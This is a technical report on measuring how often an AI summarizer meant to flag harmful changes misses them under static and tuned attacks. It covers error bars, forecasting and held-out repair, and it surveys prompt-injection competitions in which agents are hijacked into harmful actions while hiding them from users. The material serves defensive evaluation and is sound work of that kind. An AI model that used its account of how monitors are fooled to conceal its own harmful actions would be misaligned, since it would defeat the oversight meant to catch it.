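*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) first compares each process, file or connection with what is normal for its identity. For example, it would flag a web server process that behaves like a file-search tool. Several language-model agents then investigate the alerts and write a report, so the whole system resembles a change summarizer. The team used the released code to alter one dataset and found that ProvAgent's detection stayed stable.

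That result shows that ProvAgent resists an attack that worked on older detectors, but not how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it. An attack is adaptive only relative to a particular target. Goyal and colleagues adapted their tactics to the detectors they examined, but the same code is a static attack on ProvAgent because they finished it before ProvAgent existed.

Yan and colleagues say the stability arises because added normal activity makes a process less consistent with its identity, and so more suspicious. An adaptive attacker would look for cases where this reasoning fails, but a test that reuses code doesn't include that search. The test measured detection, so it also doesn't show whether the written report would still convey the attack.

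A detector can also perform consistently under attack and still miss a lot. Without any manipulation, ProvAgent's first stage flagged 19 malicious items in that dataset and missed 53. Yan and colleagues intended this stage to find a few starting points for the language-model agents, which then recovered many of the other signs of attack. A change summarizer with a similar miss rate would be seriously inadequate even if no one tried to fool it.

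In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) implemented five types of attack based on earlier studies instead of just running existing code. Three types altered the graph that the detector had to judge, and two altered the detector's training data. The test was also static, with each type run at preset strengths that changed 10%, 20% or 50% of the targeted parts of the graph.

MirGuard's performance dropped much less under attack than that of three older detectors. When an attack changed connections at the 50% setting, MirGuard's F1 score, which combines detections and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.989 to 0.887. Threatrace, an older detector, fell from 0.949 to 0.489.

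Raising the setting from 10% to 50% makes an attack larger, but the attack still uses no feedback from MirGuard. A tuned attack might do more damage while changing far less of the graph, because it would concentrate on what MirGuard relies on. MirGuard's good scores may also partly reflect its training, which included random changes to connections, nodes and attributes similar to those in the test. As in the ProvAgent test, the team altered recorded graphs instead of carrying out new attacks on a running system.

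Reused attacks may be particularly weak tests of detectors with a new design. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban, a separate team at the University of Manitoba, point out that evasion methods that worked on earlier detectors largely do not address newer ones, which model the full context of each process or file.

Jain and colleagues measured how much less often attacks succeed against a new model. They took 62 successful attacks, each a fixed sequence of inputs, and replayed each one three times against each of the three models. Replays succeeded 67% of the time against the model the attack had originally beaten and 12% of the time against the other two. Attacks found against Opus beat it again in 16 of 36 replays, while those found against GPT-5.4 or Gemini beat it in 4 of 150. Testing Opus only with attacks found against the other models would therefore have made it look nearly immune.

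Reused attacks sometimes work. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, about the same rate as attacks found against Gemini itself. When a reused attack succeeds, the developer has found a real weakness and should fix it, but a failed one is little evidence of what a tuned attack would do.

The same reasoning applies when the company updates its own summarizer. Suppose it rewrites the prompt and replays the 68 change records whose harmful effects the old version missed. The new version reports the effect in 60 of them. The rewrite fixed many known failures, but the company can't conclude that the new miss rate is 8 in 200, or 4%. The policy developed those attacks against the old prompt and might find different weaknesses in the new one. To measure the tuned miss rate again, the company has to rerun the tuning procedure against the new version with the same budget and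 test the resulting attacks on fresh held-out tasks.

### Why the gap doesn't carry over to another summarizer

The gap measured on one summarizer is not a reliable correction for another's static score, though reusing it would save the time and money that tuning takes. Suppose a second summarizer has a static miss rate of 2%. Adding the first summarizer's 31-point gap predicts a tuned rate of 33%, while multiplying by its tuned-to-static ratio of about 11 predicts about 23%. The data give no reason to prefer either method, and the true rate could be 5% or 60%.

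A static score depends on both how good the summarizer is and how closely the test attacks resemble those its developers prepared for. If the developers of the second summarizer had trained it on published attacks, its static rate might have fallen from 10% to 2% without tuned attacks becoming any harder. The gap would then be larger, even though the summarizer was no worse. MetaSecAlign's rise from 2% to 96% is consistent with this pattern.

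Systems with identical static scores can also differ in how often tuned attacks beat them. One of Jain and colleagues' scenarios tests whether a coding assistant will reveal a secret from another user's session. In the main test, no attacker beat Opus or GPT-5.4 in the first round. By round 15, attackers had beaten Opus in 9 of 15 contests and GPT-5.4 in 1 of 15. No ratio could have predicted this difference, because both models started from zero. The contrast was similar in a larger repeat, where attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 contests and GPT-5.4 in 6 of 60.

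The overall rates for the two models, 7.9% and 9.5%, were close enough for chance to explain the difference. But even if two summarizers had the same overall gap, one might be easy to fool about new login keys and the other about data sent to outsiders. A correction that worked for the overall rate could therefore fail badly for one kind of harm.

Using the same language model in both summarizers doesn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which every team built its defence on gpt-oss-20b but chose its own prompts and surrounding software. Excluding two entries with frequent technical failures, attackers' success rates ranged from about 9% against the best defence to 32% against the worst. A summarizer's prompt, event filter and word limit could affect its tuned miss rate just as much.

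A static score gives only a rough minimum for the miss rate under tuned attacks. An attacker who can tune can also reuse the old attacks wherever they still work, so the tuned rate should be at least as high as the static one, apart from chance. Measuring how much higher requires tuning an attack against that particular summarizer.

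## Putting error bars on a miss rate

The summarizer missed 6 of 200 harmful effects under static attacks and 68 of 200 under tuned ones. Another 50 tasks from the same source would have given slightly different counts. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the random choice of tasks could affect the measured miss rate. If the company repeated the test many times with new tasks and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true miss rate.

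### Intervals for a single rate

The textbook interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a measured rate p in n episodes. It works badly when misses are rare. For one miss in 200 episodes, it runs from −0.5% to 1.5%. For no misses, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true miss rate is certain to be zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the textbook interval on simulated tests whose true scores they knew. With 100 questions per test, the 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or one that Wilson published in 1927, which is easy to calculate:

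centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the tuned attacks, p is 0.34 and n is 200, which gives a centre of 0.343 and a half-width of 0.065, or an interval from 27.8% to 40.8%. For the static attacks, the interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4% and extends further above the measured 3% than below it. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely gives the same interval for the static attacks to one decimal place.

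The gap between the two rates needs its own interval. Bowyer and colleagues mention a method by Newcombe that builds one from the two Wilson intervals. The lower end of the gap combines the distance from 34% down to 27.8% with the distance from 3% up to 6.4%:

0.31 − √(0.062² + 0.034²) = 0.24

The upper end, calculated from the other two distances, is 0.38. If all the episodes are independent, the gap is therefore between about 24 and 38 percentage points.

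Results for a single severity grade are much less certain. For 6 misses among 20 critical effects, the interval would run from 15% to 52%.

### Episodes that share a task

Each of the company's tasks has four episodes, so the episodes are not independent. If one project's build produces an unusually long change record, the summarizer may miss all four effects planted in it. Four such misses are weaker evidence than four misses in unrelated projects.

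The design effect measures how much information this costs. For m episodes per task and a correlation of ρ between episodes from the same task, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With four episodes per task and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9. The 200 episodes then carry as much information as 200 / 1.9, or about 105, independent ones. Using 105 in Wilson's formula widens every interval:

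| Result | Interval if episodes were independent | Interval with a within-task correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Static miss rate, 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% | 1.1% to 8.3% |
| Tuned miss rate, 34% | 27.8% to 40.8% | 25.7% to 43.5% |
| Gap, 31 points | 24 to 38 points | 21 to 41 points |

The interval for the gap still treats the static and tuned episodes as independent samples. Both sets of episodes use the same tasks, so a paired analysis would probably give a somewhat narrower interval.

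The company can estimate the correlation from its own results by counting the misses in each task. Suppose the 68 tuned misses fell like this:

| Misses among a task's four episodes | Tasks in the test | Tasks expected if episodes were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 11 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.7 |

Too many tasks have very low or very high miss rates for the episodes within a task to be independent. To measure this dependence, the company compares every pair of episodes within a task. A miss lies 0.66 above the overall miss rate of 0.34, and any other result lies 0.34 below it. The product of the two deviations is positive when both episodes had the same result and negative when they differed. The formula, which Bowyer and colleagues take from earlier work by Miller, sums these products over all ordered pairs, divides by the square of the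 total number of episodes, and adds the result to the squared standard error. This raises the standard error from 3.3 to 4.6 percentage points, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3.

The increase can be larger. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing evaluations, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. With only four episodes per task, the standard error can at most double, which happens when all four episodes of a task always have the same result.

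Running more episodes on the same tasks soon stops narrowing the error bars. If episodes on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample from 50 tasks cannot exceed 50 / 0.3, or 167. One episode on each of 200 tasks would do better. If several tasks come from the same code repository, the company should group episodes by repository rather than by task.

The correction is also only approximate in small tests. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals from the clustered formula were too narrow when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group of questions its own success rate had the right coverage at every size they tried. The company could fit such a model as a check, giving each task its own miss rate.

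### When a test finds no misses

A later version of the summarizer might get through all 200 episodes without a miss. This wouldn't show that its miss rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of n independent episodes with no miss is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small rates, this is close to 3/n.

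| Independent episodes without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company that wants to claim a miss rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 independent episodes with no misses. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 4,700. A perfect score on the 20 critical effects supports only an upper bound of 13.9% on the miss rate.

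Clustering is harder to handle here because, when every result is the same, the correlation within tasks can't be estimated. The company could use the correlation of 0.3 from its earlier test, and would then need about 5,700 episodes for the 0.1% bound. The most cautious choice is to count each task once, which raises the bound for 200 clean episodes on 50 tasks from 1.5% to 5.8%.

Some methods estimate small probabilities with far fewer runs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Applied to a summarizer, the method might start with random harmful episodes and keep the 10% whose summaries sound least suspicious. It would then make small random changes to those episodes, keep the least suspicious 10% again, and repeat until some of the summaries were misses. If 10% of the episodes in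 the third round were misses, the estimated miss rate would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The paper used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive responses.

The method requires a random process to generate the inputs, and the probability it produces holds only for that process. Eshra and colleagues generated prompts from the vocabulary of a second language model, and their estimates varied substantially depending on which model they used. They describe the figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A company would need a comparable generator for harmful episodes, and nobody appears to have built one.

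### Choosing the best of many attacks

Testing several attacks and reporting the most successful one makes the miss rate look too high. Suppose the company had tuned 20 attack policies, each with a true miss rate of 30%, and tried each on 50 episodes. The standard error for one policy is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or 6.5 points. The largest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors averages about 1.87 standard errors, so the highest measured miss rate would average about 42%.

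An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this selection, because its formula assumes that nobody chose the policy for its result. In about 40% of repeats, the winner would have at least 22 misses in 50, so its 95% interval would exclude the true rate of 30%.

The problem is common on public leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined a snapshot of results for 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. It estimates that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high, which is more than the median improvement that set a new record in 2025 (0.8 points).

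Their correction repeatedly draws a smaller random sample of tasks, finds the winner on it, and measures how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. It then scales the result to the size of the full test. To check the correction, they chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winners' scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it.

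For an attack policy, the simplest remedy is to rerun the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it. A policy that reached 42% by luck will average 30% on those tasks. The company already tunes and chooses its policy on one set of tasks and measures it on another, so selection doesn't inflate the 34%. If the company instead ran three equally good policies on the held-out tasks and reported only the highest result, it would overstate the miss rate by about 4 points on average, given a standard error of 4.6 points.

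More episodes reduce the bias. With 200 episodes per policy instead of 50, the winner of the 20 policies would appear to reach about 36%. The bias is also smaller when all the policies attempt the same episodes, because an easy set then raises every score and has less effect on which policy wins.

Chance also affects individual attacks, because a language model can summarize the same change record differently each time. If 1,000 stored attacks each have a 10% chance of producing a miss, about 100 will succeed on the first run, and only about 10 of those will succeed again on the second. *The Great Pretender* (2026) notes that reported jailbreak success rates can fall sharply under stricter repeated evaluation, because attacks that passed once by chance drop out. The company should therefore summarize the record several times before adding an attack to its collection of known failures.

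### The error from a weak attacker

A weak attacker causes an error in the opposite direction. If the company's search overlooked an approach that would succeed 60% of the time, 34% is a good estimate of the miss rate against the company's own attack policy but is too low for a capable adversary. Adding episodes doesn't correct this. With 20,000 independent episodes, the interval would shrink to less than a point on either side of 34%, leaving 60% even further outside it.

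The error from selection doesn't usefully offset the error from a weak attacker, because the company can estimate how much selection adds but not how much better an unknown attacker would be. It has to look for evidence of a weak attacker separately, for example by planting a blind spot or bringing in human testers.

The lower end of the interval, 25.7%, is good evidence that at least one attacker can make the summarizer miss about a quarter of harmful effects on tasks like these. The upper end, 43.5%, bounds the miss rate for this policy but not for others.

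The interval also leaves out variation between tuning runs, because all 200 tuned attacks come from one policy. Publishing the result of every run shows that variation.

### Repeated attempts on uneven episodes

The tuned attacks produced a miss in 34% of episodes with one attempt and in 52% with ten. If the ten attempts were independent, the rate would have been 1 − 0.66¹⁰, or 98%. If they always repeated the first result, it would have stayed at 34%. The measured 52% is much closer to 34%, so the episodes must differ greatly in how easy they are to attack.

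*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this unevenness by giving each query its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over 0 to 1. Under this model, the company's two rates imply that about half the episodes have less than a 10% chance of a miss per attempt, and about a fifth have more than a 90% chance.

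Two rates can't determine the whole distribution, however. A model in which 52% of episodes have a 65% chance of a miss on each attempt and the rest are immune fits the rates almost as well. With 100 attempts, the beta model predicts at least one miss in about 65% of episodes, while this model still predicts 52%. The company therefore shouldn't extrapolate far beyond the ten attempts it made.

It can learn more from those ten by using the number of misses in each episode, not just whether there was one. The beta-binomial likelihood in the same paper uses these counts directly, so it can handle episodes with no misses. A common alternative, dividing each count by ten and fitting a beta distribution to the fractions, fails on those episodes because it requires taking the logarithm of zero.

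The counts also give the best-of-k rate for every k up to ten without assuming any distribution. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses an estimator that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. For an episode with c misses in n attempts, it is the chance that a random selection of k of those attempts includes at least one miss:

best-of-k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

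C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 misses in 10 attempts and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Treating the observed 30% as the exact probability would give 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. The company averages the estimates over its 200 episodes and calculates the interval from the variation between tasks. It should not count the 2,000 attempts as 2,000 observations, because under the beta model they provide about as much information about the one-attempt miss rate as 270 independent episodes with one attempt each.

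Language models are similarly uneven when people repeat the same harmful request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful queries to five models without any jailbreak. When Olmo-3-7B gave its single most likely response, it complied harmfully with 0.3% of the queries. Across 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each query, it did so at least once for 17.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. If each of Olmo's responses had an independent 0.3% chance of being harmful, it would almost certainly have given at least one harmful response to every query, so the chance must have been much smaller for most queries.

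Small changes in wording also shifted the estimated probability of a harmful response, often by several orders of magnitude. The team tested this by having a language model write 25 harmless rewordings each for 309 of the queries. For one query to Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. A change record with a different file name might likewise have a very different chance of being missed, so the miss rate for one version of an attack is weak evidence about the rate for similar versions.

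### Forecasting rare misses

A deployed summarizer may process far more episodes than any test includes. Jones, Tong and colleagues developed a way to use a much smaller test to estimate how bad the worst of many queries will be (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). Their method uses the fact that a query can come close to causing a failure without causing one.

The method starts with the probability p that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. For a summarizer, this would be the probability that a given change record leads to a miss, estimated by summarizing the record many times. The next step converts each probability to a score:

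score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities close to zero. The forecaster takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, these points approach a straight line if the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution. Fitting a line to the ten points and extending it gives the score that only one query in 10,000, or one in 100,000, would exceed.

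Suppose a test of 1,000 change records puts the line through the first two rows of this table. The other two rows are forecasts.

| Share of change records | Probability of a miss is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% |

Each row multiplies −log p by the same factor, about 0.65, because the scores lie on a straight line. In this example, perhaps no record in the test had more than a modest chance of a miss, but the worst of 100,000 is forecast to fool the summarizer more than a quarter of the time.

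Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer would have taken a lot of computation.

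The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries. Given that average, the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by a typical factor of more than 2,000. The probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

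Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The average error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude when the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to what a summarizer test would need. The team sampled complete responses and looked for a key term anywhere in them. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the team correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

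The main practical obstacle is the number of samples needed. Angell and colleagues reduced it by sampling from an altered copy of the model that was more likely to respond harmfully, then giving less weight to responses that the original would rarely produce. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A company could do the same with a copy of its summarizer altered to omit harmful effects more often, but only if it has access to the model's weights.

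### Forecasts when the attacker adapts

The forecasting method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so the predicted worst case gets worse only because deployment has more queries. Jones and colleagues studied adversaries who don't adapt, but they say real ones may adjust their queries to the model.

An attacker who tunes against the summarizer changes the distribution of attacks instead of drawing from it more often. A forecast from the 200 static attacks could estimate how the worst of 100,000 static attacks would perform, but it wouldn't apply to the policy that reached 34%. The company could make a separate forecast for that policy, but it would hold only until the attacker resumed tuning. The company also can't use the forecast line to extend its budget curve, because each point on that curve comes from a different policy.

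Eshra and colleagues also note that red-teaming for severe failures shifts the inputs towards those that cause them. It therefore shows where a model fails, but not how likely such failures are under the original input distribution.

Later tests of the forecasting method have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues reliably predicted the worst-case risk on 70% of 7,725 reworded queries from their estimates for the other 30%. But they divided the queries at random, so rewordings of the same request almost certainly appeared in both groups, which makes the test easier than forecasting for new requests.

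Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They trace the errors to three causes. First, chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Second, if the true relationship curves away from the line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. Third, the forecast is too low when the test happens not to include a rare kind of input. Suppose one harmful episode in 1,000 uses an approach that the summarizer nearly always misses. About ten such episodes would occur among 10,000 in deployment, but a test of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the ten highest test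 scores would not reflect them.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested forecasts under a change in distribution. They made forecasts from the mildest family of prompts in a game where users try to extract a password from a language model, then checked them against the other families. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. This test covered a single, fixed change, whereas an adapting attacker can keep changing its methods toward whatever works. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that even a very small difference between two distributions can produce an arbitrarily large forecasting error if the deployment is large enough.

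Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. This reduced the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60, and it worked about as well when the prompts changed between test and deployment. But training for that change required samples of the deployment prompts, and a company has no samples of attacks its adversary hasn't developed yet.

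## Improving the summarizer without fitting it to known attacks

The tuned attack policy produces harmful episodes that the company's summarizer fails to report, and the company will want to use them to fix the summarizer. The fixed version will almost certainly do better on similar attacks, but that doesn't show how it would do against an attacker who tunes new attacks against it.

### How a summarizer learns the test

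The company runs the policy on the 50 tasks it reserved for improving the summarizer, so the held-out tasks aren't used in the repair. It sorts the resulting misses into families of attacks that get the summarizer to leave out the harm in the same way. It sets one family aside. For each of the others, it adds a warning to the summarizer's prompt and a few examples with corrected summaries.

These additions describe what the old attacks looked like. A summarizer can follow them perfectly by recognizing those features, without getting better at finding the change in a long record that the task did not call for. The old attacks then fail and the score improves, but an attacker who can read the new summaries will look for another approach.

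To find out how much the fix achieved, the company tests the new version on 50 fresh tasks, again with four harmful effects each:

| Attack | Miss rate before the fix | Miss rate after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The old policy, tuned against the old version | 34% | 4% (8 of 200) |
| A policy tuned with 10,000 queries against the version it attacks | 34% | 29% (58 of 200) |
| The family kept out of the fix | 33% | 31% (62 of 200) |

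The company should report 29% as the new version's miss rate, together with the budget of 10,000 queries. Like the earlier 34%, this is the rate for an attacker who has practised against the summarizer in use. The 4% applies only to an attacker still using attacks tuned to the old version.

The fix may not have helped at all against an attacker who re-tunes. If episodes from the same task have a correlation of 0.3, as before, the 95% interval for the five-point improvement runs from about −8 to 18 points.

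The report should also include the 31%, because it shows that the repair barely carried over to an approach the repairers hadn't seen. The two-point difference from 29% could easily be due to chance. If the locked-away family had reached 45%, that would have shown that the re-tuned policy was a weak attacker, since a better one would have found that family or an equally effective one. The company would then have to report the 45% and improve its search for attacks.

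### Evidence from models trained to resist attacks

No published study appears to have made this comparison for a change summarizer. The closest evidence comes from training language models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data the model reads.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind evaluates its Gemini models against such attacks. When Gemini uses tools that read untrusted data, instructions hidden in that data can make it mishandle a user's data or permissions. Training on known attacks can leave a model open to new ones. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that use such training, and tuned attacks succeeded against them at least 96% of the time.

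One likely reason is the quality of the training attacks. *LocalAlign* (2026) points out that existing defences are trained on handwritten or template-based attacks rather than attacks optimized to make the model fail.

However, training on stronger attacks doesn't necessarily make a model more robust to new ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, each of which supplied training attacks for the same small model, Qwen3-4B. During training, one attacker succeeded 69% of the time and the other 33%. The more successful attacker produced the less robust model. The strongest of three attacks that neither model had trained on succeeded 47.5% of the time against that model and 27.5% against the other.

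He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once an attacker finds an approach that works, it earns more reward by reusing it than by searching for another. Both attackers had features meant to keep their output varied, but these measured differences in wording, so an attacker could satisfy them by rephrasing the same approach. A model trained on thousands of rephrased copies may learn to resist only that approach.

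Their own method rewards an attacker for successes that combinations of previously discovered components can't explain. Attacks tuned against the resulting models succeeded 0% to 10% of the time on AgentDojo, depending on the model. These rates are low, but they come from the method's developers and a limited set of search attacks. The method suggests that the company should count the families it has found rather than the misses.

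OpenAI has tried to avoid relying on a fixed collection of attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an attacker and several defenders at the same time. In each round, the attacker receives a task, a place to insert text and a harmful goal. It tries variants on a defender and submits one. The attacker earns a reward if the submitted attack is valid and works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks.

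OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it calls its most robust model to date against prompt injection. It had also used earlier, weaker attackers of this kind in training every production model since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red still found working attacks against all the earlier GPT-5 models, so training against the weaker attackers had not protected those models from a better one. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

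The company could build a similar loop by repeatedly alternating between tuning attacks and repairing the summarizer. It would then need a different attacker for the final measurement, because the one in the loop would have shaped the summarizer's defences.

### Keeping out whole families

Holding out individual attacks at random would falsely reassure the company, for much the same reason that dividing episodes at random instead of by task would. A large public competition shows how similar successful attacks can be. In the competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 language models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user. This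 need for concealment makes the competition more relevant to summarizers than most tests of prompt injection.

In a sample of the participants' 8,648 successful attacks, the researchers found a group of 63 nearly identical ones, all from one person. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If a company split such a group at random between repair and testing, nearly every test attack would have a close copy in the repair set.

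Attacks in the same family may share no wording, so the company should group attacks by how they caused the omission, not by similar text, and have a person check the groups. Many attacks will fit more than one group. When Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attempts into 27 strategies, each attempt used four on average. To keep a family out of the repair set, the company has to remove every attack that uses that family's approach, even if the attack also uses others.

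*TRACER* (2026) uses a weaker separation between training and testing. It tests a defence on new tasks and rephrased attacks, but deliberately uses the same attack families in both stages. The paper concludes that the defence did not merely memorize exact strings, but claims robustness only to known attacks or others from the same families.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) goes further. It trains a detector on three of four attack families and tests it on the fourth, leaving out each family in turn. The detector, AdvGuard, looks for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. It caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. AdvGuard may generalize very well, or the four families may be similar in the features it uses. These were also existing attacks that nobody had tuned against AdvGuard, so the result corresponds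 to the company's 31%, not its 29%.

Leaving out each attack family in turn also lets a company test its repair method on unseen families and still fix every known family before release. A company that knows its summarizer misses a family 31% of the time shouldn't leave that unfixed in deployment. With four families, it can make four trial repairs, each leaving out a different family, and test each repair on the family it left out. The results indicate how well this kind of repair carries over to a new family. The company can then release a version repaired against all four and measure that version with a freshly tuned policy.

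### Attacks from a weaker version

Replaying old attacks is also misleading because attacks that work on weak systems often fail against stronger ones. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the others. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, none worked on Opus and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also concludes that attacks tend to transfer from robust models to less robust ones, but not the other way.

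The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers tested only 44 attacks and ran each one once per model. Some attacks failed when rerun on the model they had originally succeeded against. Participants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another during the competition, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

If summarizers behave similarly, the company should expect the same 4% from any repair that makes its summarizer somewhat stronger. Old attacks will mostly stop working, even if new ones are still easy to find. Attacks tuned against the new version are more useful to keep because they will probably also work on weaker summarizers.

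### Separating attack from repair

After every fix, the company should tune a new attacker with at least the same budget. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes such a design, which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each undefended model and each of two defended versions. Each attacker then got eight attempts at each of 108 held-out examples and 100 training examples.

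Different people should attack and repair the summarizer. The attackers should see each new version, including its prompt. The repairers should see misses from the open attack families but not the locked-away family or the attackers' current ideas, because someone who knows which attack is coming can hardly avoid writing an instruction that fits it.

A third person keeps the sealed set, which contains the final tasks, their planned effects and the stored attacks from the locked-away family. This person runs each test and logs the date, the version, who asked for the test, what that person learned and what they decided afterwards. The last two entries matter most because the sealed set loses its value as people base decisions on its results.

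### Why each look at the sealed set has a cost

Suppose the repair team tries a new prompt, learns its score on the sealed set, keeps the prompt if the score improved, and repeats. Some of the improvements will be luck, and by keeping them the team gradually fits the summarizer to that set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for any data that analysts use repeatedly. The usual error calculation stops being valid once the team has seen the first score, because that score influences what the team tests next.

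One of their arguments relies on counting the versions that the answers could lead to. If the team learns only "pass" or "fail" each time, it tests one version on its first look, one of two possible versions on its second, one of four on its third, and so on. Over five looks, a fixed procedure for choosing versions could lead to at most 31. An error bound that holds for all 31 at once also holds for the ones the team tests. If the team instead learns the exact number of misses in 200 episodes, each answer has 201 possible values, and the number of possible versions exceeds a billion.

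Combining this count with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the largest error to allow for at 95% confidence. The figures are for 200 independent episodes:

| Looks at the sealed set | Team learns only pass or fail | Team learns the exact number of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 5 | 13 points | 25 points |
| 20 | 21 points | 51 points |

These are worst cases, and real errors will usually be smaller. Even for a single look, Wilson's interval for a 34% rate extends only about 6.5 points either way. But the table shows why the company should release as little information as possible. It could allow five looks, with the first four revealing only whether the summarizer met a pass mark fixed in advance. The fifth can reveal the exact number of misses without increasing the worst-case error, provided the company then retires the set and makes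 no further choices from it.

Dwork and colleagues also give an algorithm, Thresholdout, that allows many more checks against the sealed set. The team measures a result on its own data, and the algorithm compares it with the result on the sealed set. If the two are close, the team learns only that. If they differ by more than a threshold, the check fails and the team receives the sealed-set result with random noise added. The permitted number of checks grows exponentially with the size of the sealed set, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) presents a stricter alternative that returns only yes or no.

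*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a rule for machine learning competitions in which participants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The rule releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the version without a preset margin, the improvement must exceed one standard error of the difference between the two submissions' scores.

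Suppose the company's repaired summarizer misses 58 of 200 effects, and the next version fixes 12 of those misses but introduces nine new ones, for a total of 55. The improvement of 1.5 points is smaller than its standard error, which is 2.3 points if the episodes are independent, so the Ladder would report 29% again. This would keep the repairers from building on a change that may have been luck.

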